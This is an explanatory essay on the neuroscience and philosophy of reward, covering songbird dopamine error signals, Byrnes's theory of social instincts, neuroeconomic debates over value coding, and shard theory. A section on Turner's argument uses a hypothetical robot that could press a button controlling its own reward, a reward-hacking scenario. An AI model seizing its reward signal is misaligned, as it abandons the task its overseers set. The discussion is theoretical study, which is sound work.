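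In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues recorded from adult finches as they sang. A computer sometimes played a brief sound over one syllable, so that the bird seemed to hear himself make a mistake. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable and more at the moment when a distortion could have occurred but did not.

The response also depended on what the bird had come to expect. *How Practice Makes Perfect* (Simons Foundation, 2017) describes an experiment in which the researchers distorted one syllable 50% of the time and another 20%. If a clean syllable counts as 1 and a distorted one as 0, the bird should predict 0.5 for the first syllable and 0.8 for the second. A clean rendition then gives an error of 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. As these errors would suggest, the neurons responded more strongly to the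 first.

The birds in that study were adults and their mistakes were artificial, but Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young finches as they learned a total of 25 syllables. They measured dopamine in Area X, a part of the striatum used for singing, and compared each rendition of a syllable with the 11 before it. Dopamine rose after unusually good renditions for 24 of the syllables and fell after unusually bad ones for all 25. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song also tended to change in the direction that had come with more dopamine.

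Kasdin and colleagues counted a rendition as good if it was close to the bird's own adult song, not the tutor's. This weakens the evidence that dopamine tracks similarity to the tutor. If dopamine reinforced some renditions for any reason, the adult song would end up resembling them, so they would count as good. However, when a bird was adding an element of the tutor's song to his own, renditions with that element came with more dopamine. Kasdin and colleagues also cite experiments that support a causal role for dopamine. When researchers activated the dopamine inputs to Area X during high-pitched renditions of a syllable, the birds began to sing it at a higher pitch.

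It is still unknown how a memory could produce an error signal. Gong and colleagues propose that a circuit in the bird's auditory areas learns to cancel the tutor's song. Suppose a syllable in the tutor's song excites two neurons at rates of 5 and 2, and inhibition grows until it cancels both. If the young bird's own version later produces rates of 5 and 3, the inhibition leaves 0 and 1, which indicates the error. The researchers simulated four versions of such a circuit and compared them with recordings from finches. The best fit was the version that learned through changes in connections involving inhibitory neurons, and its error signals could train a simple program to copy a song. This shows that a brain could build such a standard without an outside teacher scoring its attempts, but not that finches do it this way.

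Something innate may help select which song becomes the standard. Young finches copy a live tutor but not a song from a loudspeaker. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes an experiment in which a live tutor, but not a recording, made midbrain neurons release dopamine in a forebrain area involved in song. When the researchers stimulated this pathway with light while a loudspeaker played a song, the birds learned it. In *Song preferences predict the quality of vocal learning in zebra finches*, Rodríguez-Saltos, Bhise and colleagues (2023) let young finches press keys to hear songs and found that, early in learning, the birds preferred their father's song to a neighbour's. The genome seems to specify how a bird acquires a standard, while the standard itself comes from experience.

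What counts as reward can also change within minutes. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) compared dopamine responses to clean and distorted syllables. The difference averaged 7.4 on a standardized scale when a male bird sang alone and 3.4 when he sang to a female. Her calls during his song produced a strong dopamine response in Area X. Her calls when he was silent had much less effect, and recorded calls had no reliable effect. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, thinks the change stops the bird from practising when it is time to perform.

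Song-related dopamine may also have other functions. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found that dopamine rises when a finch starts a song sequence. When they suppressed the signal at those moments, adult songs gradually deteriorated. Treating all the dopamine in Area X as a score for song quality would therefore misinterpret some of it.

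### How could a fixed circuit reward friendship?

A finch can compare a sound it hears with one it remembers. Human rewards seem to depend on more abstract things, such as whether a friend is pleased or a colleague is disappointed. The human genome evolved before those particular people existed, so it is unclear how it could make their opinions matter.

Marblestone has developed the second hypothesis of his 2016 paper, that the brain has many loss functions. He told Patel that evolution may have put much of the brain's complexity into these functions, so that together they make up a curriculum. AI researchers, by contrast, tend to use mathematically simple losses, such as the error in predicting the next word. Marblestone's account of how the brain's training signals reach learned concepts comes from Byrnes, who presents the latest version of his theory in a May 2026 preprint, *Neuroscience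 of human social instincts*.

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series, he estimates that the learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain. In his view, its connections start out random, so its outputs are useless until it learns. The steering subsystem follows rules that the genome specifies, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

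Each subsystem processes sensory input separately. For example, a mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead, which is often a bird of prey. The genome can connect the escape circuit to a crude shape detector in the superior colliculus, an evolutionarily old visual area in the brainstem, but not to "bird" neurons in the visual cortex, because what the mouse has seen determines which neurons come to represent birds.

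Friendship is harder, because a crude detector can't recognize it. A person's idea of a particular friend is a pattern of activity in the cortex that genes could not have specified in advance. To learn to connect that pattern to reward, the brain would need a signal that indicates when the connection is right. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem, after an older puzzle about how symbols get their meaning.

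His solution uses learned predictors, or "thought assessors". Suppose a spider skitters towards a child, and an innate circuit that detects small, dark, skittering things makes the child flinch. A predictor, perhaps in the amygdala, receives input from many cortical neurons and learns to predict the flinch. Its connections from neurons that represent spiders strengthen because they help with the prediction, while those from neurons that represent the wallpaper do not. Later, someone tells the child that there is a spider behind the door. The word activates the spider neurons, the predictor responds, and its output triggers the innate reaction even though the child has seen nothing. The steering subsystem is reacting to the predictor's signal and still has no concept of a spider.

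In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the same idea to imprinting. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object, usually its mother but sometimes a boot or a box. On his account, a crude detector responds to anything roughly like a mother and trains a predictor to recognize that object by sight. The predictor then stops learning, and the gosling gets reward for staying near whatever activates the predictor. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in how such circuits could work, not as an established account of geese.

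A friend's feelings need a further step, which the online version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* sets out. One predictor learns to recognize pleasure and displeasure from a person's own experience. When the person notices somebody else, an innate signal briefly shifts attention away from the person's own body, so the predictor now responds to how the other person seems to feel. A second innate variable marks the other person as friend or enemy, and a third reflects how important the encounter is. A simple formula for the proposal would be:

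reward = friendliness × importance × the other person's apparent pleasure

If friendliness is 0.8, importance is 2 and the friend seems unhappy, at −0.5, the reward is −0.8, and the person has a reason to help. If friendliness is −0.8, the same unhappiness gives a reward of +0.8, which is schadenfreude. Someone might first become a friend by, for example, providing food when the person is hungry. The circuit would also make people want others to like them, because it responds strongly to eye contact, and people are usually thinking about the person they make eye contact with.

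If this is right, concern for particular people could develop from circuits that contain no information about them. Byrnes is confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, but calls the specific social circuits he proposes speculative and "oversimplified at best".

### Cell types and loneliness

One argument for the two subsystems comes from counting types of neuron. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) review maps of the whole mouse brain that classify cells by the genes they use. They find the greatest variety in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum have many more neurons. The number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons in learning regions, because these regions repeat similar units, but Chen and Macosko report that it grows faster in steering regions.

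We would expect this if the genome specified little about what the cortex learns and a great deal about innate behaviour. But it doesn't show that the variety is for computing reward. Chen and Macosko give the example of swallowing, in which a brainstem circuit has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing. That circuit could need many types of neuron without training anything. The retina also has dozens of types, and nobody thinks it is a reward function. The cell counts therefore support the division between learned and innate circuits better than they support the claim that the innate part mainly trains the learned part.

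Experiments on particular cells are more informative. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *A Hypothalamic Circuit Underlying the Dynamic Control of Social Homeostasis*, separated female mice from their cage mates for up to five days. The longer the mice were apart, the more time they spent together afterwards, much as a thirstier animal drinks more. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus was active during isolation and quickly became inactive when the mice were reunited, while a second group became active.

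The researchers then used light to control the neurons. Switching on the isolation neurons made mice seek contact even when they already had company, and mice avoided a chamber where this happened. Switching these neurons off reduced the rebound after isolation. Switching on the reunion neurons also reduced the rebound, and mice preferred the chamber where this happened. The isolation neurons did not respond to food deprivation or restraint, so they don't seem to signal distress in general.

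This is strong evidence for an innate drive for company in mice, with its own cells for need and satisfaction. The dedicated cells make it less likely that mice value company only because they learned to associate it with warmth and milk. Differences between strains also make this less likely, since some showed almost no rebound and others a large one. But loneliness is more complicated than thirst. A simple homeostatic drive should make lonely people more likely to approach others, but *Hormonal and Behavioral Consequences of Social Isolation and Loneliness* reports that chronic loneliness can make them less likely to.

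The experiment also doesn't test the most distinctive part of Byrnes's theory, the learned predictors. Liu and colleagues found that mice rely on touch to tell whether they have company. A fixed circuit can detect touch, so the mice may not need learned predictors. The predictors are meant to explain cases like a person feeling lonely on a crowded train despite being touched by other passengers. Byrnes himself points out that even when rats help other rats, they may simply find the sound of a happy squeak rewarding.

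Marblestone compares the finch's song evaluator to a thought assessor. The comparison helps show that brains can compute elaborate internal rewards, but the two would learn differently, because the evaluator gets its standard from a remembered song and a thought assessor gets its standard from an innate reaction. Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that without a better map of the brain, researchers testing it would be partly guessing where to look. For a direct test, they would find neurons in the amygdala that anticipate one particular signal from the hypothalamus, then block that signal while the animal encounters something new. If the theory is right, the neurons should fail to learn about the new thing, even though the animal can still perceive and remember it.

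Byrnes concedes that the symbol grounding problem could instead mean that his starting assumption is wrong. If the cortex had some content from birth, such as neurons reserved for faces or voices, the genome could connect it directly to rewards. We would then need learned predictors to explain less.

The boundary between the subsystems may also be less clear than their names suggest. Chen and Macosko assign the pallidum, a structure deep in the forebrain, to the steering subsystem. But in *Songbird Ventral Pallidum Sends Diverse Performance Error Signals to Dopaminergic Midbrain*, Chen, Puzerey and colleagues (2019) found that part of the pallidum sends dopamine neurons signals about errors in song, and those signals depend on a learned standard. This part may only pass on what other areas have learned, but even then, researchers can't tell whether a region's signals are innate from the subsystem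 it is assigned to.

Steering circuits also change with experience. *Social Modulation during Songbird Courtship Potentiates Midbrain Dopaminergic Neurons* found that singing to a female strengthened the inputs to a male finch's dopamine neurons, although the unusually intense social contact may have exaggerated the effect. Chen and Macosko accept that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strengths of innate drives. They regard these changes as adjustments to a few variables, unlike the open-ended learning of the cortex. The distinction seems reasonable, but such changes are another reason measurements on an adult could miss earlier training signals.

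### Many inputs, and more than one output

One could write all this as a single reward function if its inputs included the body's needs, the animal's age, which other animals are present, and the outputs of its learned predictors. The finch's response to a female would then be the effect of one input, not a switch to a different function. But the genome would not fully specify this function, because part of it depends on what the animal has learned. Two people with identical steering subsystems could find different things rewarding if they had grown up among different people.

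The function would also need several outputs. Roeser and colleagues found signals of song errors in Area X but rarely in a neighbouring part of the striatum, although both areas responded to water. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. Building human-like drives into an AI would require copying which signal trains which part of the brain, not just a list of things people enjoy.

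These components compete when an animal acts. When thirsty finches were alone and silent in Roeser and colleagues' experiment, they fetched water after 78% of the cues offering it. They did so less often while singing, and least often while singing to a female, when their dopamine responses to the cues were also smaller. The finch's brain may have weighed water against courtship on a common scale and favored courtship, or courtship may have suppressed the response to water before any comparison took place.

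## Does the brain compute a single value when it chooses?

Most researchers in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices, have assumed that a brain compares its options, such as the finch's water and courtship, on a single scale. On this view, the brain combines everything that matters about an option, such as taste, amount, delay and effort, into one number called its subjective value, then picks the option with the highest value. Researchers call the scale a common currency because it covers goods of every kind.

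Evidence about learning doesn't settle whether the brain computes a single value when it chooses. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a paper on whether language models have anything like good and bad feelings, distinguishes a common currency, or single scale of value, used in learning from one used in choosing. A temporal difference learner needs rewards on a single scale so that it can subtract predicted value from them. But a brain trained this way might end up with habits and rules that select an option without rating the alternatives.

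### What consistent choices reveal

Economists usually infer what people prefer from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. Someone who takes an orange when an apple is also available reveals a preference for the orange. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) gives the conditions under which a utility function can represent such preferences. The preferences must be complete, so that the person can rank any two options, and transitive, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C. They must also not depend on context.

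These are conditions on behaviour, so someone who chose by looking up a memorized list would meet them. The economist Milton Friedman compared people making choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if calculating angles but doesn't need to know any geometry.

If a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, no fixed utility function fits, because A's utility would have to be greater than itself. A person who started with C and stuck to these preferences would pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up with C again and less money.

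A theorist could still describe the cycle in terms of value by letting the value of A depend on the alternative, so that it is high next to B and low next to C. But if values can change with every set of options, they can describe any choices. The hypothesis that an option's value stays the same when the alternatives change is more informative, and researchers can look for neurons that behave this way.

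### Neurons that track value

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006 that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, track the value of the juice a monkey chooses rather than its type or amount. They offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts. Harvard's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that chooses one unit of grape juice over three of apple half the time, so a unit of grape is worth three times as much to it as a unit of apple. These neurons fired at the same rate when the monkey chose two units of grape as when it chose six of apple.

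*Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes two other groups of neurons from the same study. One tracked the value of a particular juice on offer, and the other indicated which juice the monkey had chosen. The responses did not depend on which side of the screen the juice appeared on, so the neurons were not just planning an eye movement. In a later experiment with three juices, neurons that tracked the value of juice B responded in the same way whether the alternative was A or C. If a monkey chooses based on values like these and prefers A to B and B to C, it must also prefer A to C.

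Other experiments extended the finding beyond juice. Male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and orbitofrontal neurons reflected the trade-off. In brain scans of people, activity in or near this area also reflected trade-offs between money and food, and between money and delay.

### Damage and stimulation

*Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans* (Camille, Griffiths and colleagues, 2011) tested whether choices depend on these signals by studying people with damage to a region that includes the orbitofrontal cortex. Medical Xpress' *Researchers determine region of the brain necessary for making decisions* (2011) describes the task. Participants got 11 sheets of paper, each listing bundles of juice boxes and chocolate bars, and picked one bundle from each sheet. On one sheet the options were six boxes and two bars, three boxes and three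 bars, or four bars alone, so each extra bar meant three fewer boxes. The exchange rate and the budget changed from sheet to sheet.

A participant who picks two bars over six boxes should not later pick two boxes over six bars. If more is better, that participant should prefer six bars to two bars, two bars to six boxes, and six boxes to two boxes. Most people without the damage never contradicted themselves like this, while all but one of the patients did so at least once. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai concluded that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values.

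A later study makes this conclusion doubtful. Counting contradictions doesn't distinguish people with circular preferences from people who merely waver. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 60% of the time. If they answer each question once, independently, their answers will form a cycle 24% of the time.

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, therefore had people make the same choices 15 times. They tested 13 patients with this damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people, using artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. If every choice follows some transitive ranking, even one that varies from choice to choice, the probabilities must satisfy this condition for any three options:

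P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The waverer scores 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. Someone who follows the cycle 90% of the time at each step scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7.

None of the 13 patients significantly violated the condition for any kind of item, but their choices were more variable. In a separate set of choices that they made only once, 9.93% conflicted with their own overall ranking, compared with 5.71% for healthy people. But the figure for people with other frontal damage was almost as high, at 9.09%. So the region seems to make preferences steadier without being their only source. Yu and colleagues add that it might do this by helping people remember their earlier choices, which would not require it to compute values.

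Stimulation provides stronger evidence. *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attempt to raise the value of one juice artificially. Neurons for different juices are mixed together, so an electrode affects both. The researchers solved this problem by using range adaptation, the tendency of these neurons to spread their firing rates over the range of values on offer.

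Suppose grape juice varies from 0 to 2 units of value during a session and apple juice from 0 to 6. Suppose also that the neurons for each juice fire between 0 and 20 times a second. An extra 2 spikes a second corresponds to 0.2 units for grape but 0.6 for apple, so a weak current that adds 2 spikes a second to both groups should push the monkey towards apple.

Across 97 sessions with two monkeys, a weak current tended to shift choices towards the juice with the wider range. In some cases the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts. The bias usually changed as predicted.

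In another experiment, the monkeys saw the offers one after the other. A strong current during either offer made them favour the other one, as if it had interrupted their valuation of the offer on the screen. The current also made choices more erratic when it came during the second offer, perhaps because the monkeys were then comparing the two.

Distraction could explain the results with strong currents, but it does not easily explain why a weak current favours the juice with the wider range. The weak-current result is good evidence that value signals in the area affect choices between juices. Padoa-Schioppa told Bhandari (2020), in *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices*, that the same circuit probably also handles decisions about careers and marriage, which is a much bigger claim. Range adaptation means that the same firing rate stands for different values in different sessions,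 so the rate alone is not a fixed utility.

The results from rodents conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, found that silencing the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats did not affect their choices between goods. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. But silencing the outer part in mice badly disrupted their choices in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020). Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, found that rats needed both a part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected part of the striatum to make economic choices. Differences in the tasks or the exact locations silenced may explain the disagreement.

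### The case against values in the brain

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that brains can calculate values when they need to, but argue that brains don't normally choose this way. They use "value" to mean a number that belongs to an option itself, on a scale that covers all goods.

They first argue that choice does not require such numbers. Someone offered an orange or a car usually knows at once which one meets their need. A person looking for a flat can compare rents, stop if one is clearly better, and otherwise compare locations. When people in laboratory studies have to uncover information piece by piece, they tend to look at one attribute across all the options instead of adding up everything about one option first. Such rules also predict many of the inconsistencies in people's choices.

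Learning can also produce good choices without a value for each option. In an actor-critic system, the critic predicts the reward from a situation as a whole, and the actor stores tendencies to take particular actions. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's tendencies might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. The actor chooses as well as possible, but nobody could tell from its tendencies that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

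Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues that suggests people learn in a similar way. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and which of two others lost less often. They later chose between the option that won less often and the one that lost less often. They tended to choose the one that lost less often, which they had learned to favour over its original partner. This could also happen if the brain computed values and rescaled them for each pair, but not if it valued all four options accurately on a common scale.

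Hayden and Niv then argue that neural signals that rise and fall with value may encode something else, such as attention or the vigor of movement, since better options increase both. Some apparent value signals may also represent the identity of the options. If a neuron responds most to grape juice, less to apple and least to water, it will look like a value neuron in any monkey that ranks them in that order. With only a few options, some neurons will do this by chance and others will show the reverse. Researchers find both patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex, where most neurons are unrelated to value.

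In early recordings by Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to an option paired with a better one and strongly to the same option paired with a worse one. Hayden and Niv think this looks like the result of a comparison rather than an input to one. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute it to range adaptation instead. The stimulation results favour their explanation for juices, because if the neurons encoded a juice's identity, there would be no reason to expect the range of amounts to matter.

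Finally, researchers infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value, and they have no independent measure of value to check against. Any theory of value in the brain faces this problem, but Hayden and Niv suggest a way to make progress. If neurons represent value, their response to two offers of 0.1 ml of juice together should resemble their response to a single offer of 0.2 ml with a different cue. The response should also stay the same if mere familiarity makes the animal choose an option more often. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested whether the signals add up this way.

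Even a perfect match between choices and a utility function would not show that the brain computes utilities. Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) showed in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* that many utility models can be converted into rules that prioritize one attribute and never compute a utility. They also found that both kinds of model often predict similar neural responses.

A person can choose the option with the higher total value without calculating any totals. Suppose one flat scores 7 for size and 2 for location, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores gives 9 and 8, so the first flat wins. A person could instead notice that the first flat is better by 3 on size and the second is better by 2 on location, and choose the first because its advantage is larger. With two attributes whose scores add up, this rule always picks the option with the higher total. It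 still requires an exchange rate between size and location. When inferring a person's values from choices, whether this exchange rate is stable may matter more than whether the brain computes totals.

### Preferences made on the spot

The exchange rate often isn't stable. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published an experiment using pairs of gambles. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the bets were worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants first chose one bet from each pair, and later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

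Of the 173 participants, 127 set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. This is called preference reversal. A common explanation is that people start from the amount they could win when they set a price, but give more weight to the chance of winning when they choose. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people have no stored value to report in such cases and construct a preference when asked.

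The brain might still compute a value when it constructs a preference. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) had people learn the values of three options and report them before making any choices. The reported values already depended on context, so the distortion did not arise only when people compared the options. Preference reversals are therefore strong evidence against a fixed utility function, but weaker evidence against a temporary value that the brain calculates as needed.

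### Comparing before evaluating

Recent recordings provide new evidence for both sides. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, showed monkeys options whose attributes appeared as separate cues, and tracked where they looked. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded to the value of the attribute a monkey was looking at, regardless of the option's other attributes. In the commentary *Compare first, evaluate later*, Hayden (2025) argues that the brain may compare before it evaluates, which reverses the order in the standard theory and is close to the rule for choosing a flat. However, showing the attributes separately may have encouraged the monkeys to compare them one at a time, and they might combine the attributes of a single familiar juice more readily.

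Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, report evidence for a combined value in another area, the amygdala. According to the continuity axiom, if an animal prefers gamble A to B and B to C, some probabilistic mixture of A and C should be just as attractive as B. Two macaques made choices that fitted this axiom. In a task without choices, neurons also responded equally to combinations of reward amount and probability that the monkeys found equally attractive. Because the monkeys weren't choosing between options in this task, these responses are hard to explain as the result of a comparison, though they might still reflect attention or arousal.

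Some human choices that seem to depend on learned values may not. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (2025) explains them with a short-lived memory of recent outcomes and a slow habit process that strengthens whatever action a person takes, whether or not it succeeds. In simulations, the habit process alone performed at chance, but when working memory guided some of the choices, the habits came to resemble the behaviour of a learner that tracks values. The action prediction errors in the tail of the mouse striatum could support habits of this kind.

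*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026) defends the standard view, arguing that evidence from choices, reaction times, computational models and brain imaging all supports it. This agreement is less persuasive where value-free rules predict the same results, as they often do in choices between two options. *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2026), a systematic review, lists as an unresolved controversy whether choice always requires a combined value.

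Both sides could be partly right, since a brain could compute values when choosing between similar juices and use habits or rules for other choices. The adding-up test would be most informative with goods of different kinds. Suppose a monkey finds a picture as attractive as 0.1 ml of juice, and the picture plus 0.1 ml of juice as attractive as 0.2 ml of juice. Neurons that represent value in a common currency should then respond to the picture and juice together as they do to 0.2 ml of juice alone.

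## Are a person's values the reward function or what reward has trained?

Something must make a person care about friends, health or cake, whether the brain chooses by computing values or by following rules, and reward is the obvious candidate. If the signal that trains an animal to press a lever is also what the animal wants, then a full description of the brain's reward function would also describe the person's values.

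*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) explains why it is hard to believe that a person's values are the reward function. In reinforcement learning theory, reward has two roles. It updates the learner's estimates, so in people it should be simple enough to be innate. It is also what the agent ultimately aims at, so in people it should cover the things they live for. It is difficult to find anything in a person that fills both roles.

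AI researchers often assume that one can think of any goal as maximizing a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan call this the reward hypothesis in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and they want the field to reconsider it.

If reward is the innate signal that food, sex and injury trigger, it can drive learning. But science and love are then only means to more of the signal, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. De Font-Reaulx objects that people regard behaviour of this kind, such as compulsive scrolling, as pathological, and can resist it on reflection. If reward is instead the achievement of whatever a person wants for its own sake, such as a child's flourishing, then people can value love for its own sake. But they have to learn goals like these, and that learning needs a target, which the goals were meant to provide.

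De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence about a quantity he calls basic value, much as light on the retina is evidence about distance. On his account, the mind estimates basic value and tries to obtain it. Suppose a meal has a basic value of 2 and produces signals that vary but average 2. Temporal difference learning will then settle around 2, the right estimate. If sugar adds 3 to every signal, learning will settle around 5, and eating more meals won't correct the error. But the person can correct it by thinking, as when someone reads that a donut has 600 calories and wants it less.

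This explains why pressing the button seems pointless, since it only produces misleading evidence. It is less helpful for working out what human values are, because De Font-Reaulx defines basic value as whatever quantity regulates motivation in the mind, which leaves open what makes one estimate of it better than another.

Others look for values among the things that reward has trained. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, identifies them with mental representations that encode predicted value. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that values can also lie in how an agent represents the possibilities, not only in reward or predicted value. For example, someone who never thinks of reading a friend's diary doesn't need to give that option a low score.

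### Why reward might not be the target

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more mechanical argument that reward is not the optimization target. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Such an agent would rather get the reward of eating pizza without any pizza than eat pizza without the reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce reward optimizers.

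The argument starts with policy gradient methods, a common family of learning rules. After the agent acts and receives a reward, the rule changes the network to make similar actions more likely in similar situations. Suppose a robot can put trash in a bin, do nothing, or press a button that controls its reward, and does these with probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%. Binning the trash gives a reward of 1, and pressing the button would give 100.

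In a simple version of the rule, each option has a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. The score of the chosen option rises by the reward times (1 − its probability). Every other score falls by the reward times that option's probability. If the robot bins the trash, the scores change by +0.5, −0.49 and −0.01, and the probabilities become about 73%, 26% and 0.9%. The robot is now less likely to press the button, although pressing it would have brought a hundred times as much reward. The button's reward of 100 doesn't affect the update because the robot didn't press the button.

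Turner's next premise concerns what an agent is thinking about when reward arrives. Someone eating pizza with friends has probably been thinking about the friends, the way to the restaurant and the slice on the plate, so reward strengthens those thoughts. Reward would strengthen thoughts about reward only in someone who was already having them.

An agent therefore already cares about other things by the time it understands that a button controls its reward, and it judges whether to press the button by those things. A robot that cares about clean floors can foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons instead, and that the floors would stay dirty.

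Turner considers two replies. The first is that some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the behaviour that brings the most reward. Turner answers that these theorems assume the learner takes account of every possible action, and a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. The second reply is that training selects agents for getting high reward. Turner answers that natural selection favoured genetic fitness without producing people who aim at it, and that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably goes with it, such as clean floors.

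These answers show that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but they don't show that it is unlikely. If the robot in the example pressed the button even once, the button's score would rise by 99 and the robot would do almost nothing else. Turner accepts that this can happen and recommends keeping the button from an agent until it can foresee the effects, as one keeps cocaine from a child. So the argument depends heavily on what an agent tries and thinks about early on. Turner has since acknowledged that language models, which learn from huge amounts of text before any reinforcement learning, may have thoughts about reward from the start.

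### The child and the juice

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, applied the same reasoning to people. According to the podcast AXRP (2023), their shard theory focuses on what AI training shares with human learning within a lifetime. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, a Berkeley research centre where Turner worked, describes human values as influences on decisions, activated by particular contexts. Pope and Turner call these influences shards.

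Their main example, which the critique *Shard Theory* retells, is a baby who likes juice. The baby moves more or less at random until some juice reaches its tongue. An innate circuit detects the sugar and produces reward. Credit assignment then strengthens the brain activity from shortly before, including whatever made the baby grab and lift the juice pouch. It also strengthens some irrelevant twitches, but these do not reliably come before juice, so they do not keep gaining strength. The next time a pouch is within reach, the baby is more likely to grab it.

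Once grabbing works, reward begins to strengthen whatever puts the baby in a position to grab, such as turning towards the pouch and later crawling to it. The baby's brain is also learning to predict its surroundings, so it starts to represent where the pouch is even when it is out of sight. Thoughts about the pouch in the kitchen now also come before reward. As a result, the juice shard can use everything the child knows about the house to plan a route to juice. The child is planning to get juice, not the reward signal, and does so mainly when juice is nearby or comes to mind.

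Other rewards build other shards. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile produces reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. When several shards are active, each favours certain plans. Suppose a bakery window activates a person's sweet shard at a strength of 3 and their health shard at 2, so they buy cake. When they write a shopping list at home, the sweet shard is at 1 and the health shard is still at 2, so they leave cake off the list. No single utility for cake fits both decisions. Shard theory therefore fits the evidence that people's preferences depend on context well.

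The theory has an acknowledged gap in explaining how people change without any new reward or punishment. People often realize years later that something they did was a mistake, and they behave differently afterwards. If innate circuits respond only to crude signals such as sugar, it is unclear how this realization could weaken a shard. Byrnes's learned predictors could explain it, because they let innate circuits react to what a person is thinking about. But innate reward would then have more continuing control over people's values than the juice story suggests.

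Shard theory is also hard to test directly, because a person's shards depend on a long history of rewards that nobody recorded. Its defenders suggest testing its assumptions instead. They would give up the theory if it turned out that the brain doesn't do reinforcement learning, or that most human motives are specialized innate mechanisms.

### Refusing heroin and living for pleasure

Many people believe that heroin would be intensely rewarding and never try it. Their refusal does not by itself refute the idea that people aim at reward, because someone who cared only about reward might refuse too. For example, if heroin gave a reward of +10 a day for thirty days and then −5 a day for a year, the total would be −1,525.

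A cleaner test would rule out later harm to the user by offering a safe device that provides the same reward for the rest of a long life, while the user's children grow up without a parent. Presumably many people would refuse the device, and anyone who refuses it is not maximizing reward.

Shard theory explains the refusal by saying that a person's existing shards, such as those for children and work, favour plans that keep a powerful new drug shard from forming. On Sotala's definition, the drug's predicted value is low because the person has never used it and bases the prediction on what they know about other users. De Font-Reaulx's account treats the drug's reward as an illusion that one can discount after learning its source. All of these accounts can also explain why the person might stop refusing after a few doses. The case therefore counts against identifying values with the reward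 function, but it is not enough to determine which alternative is right.

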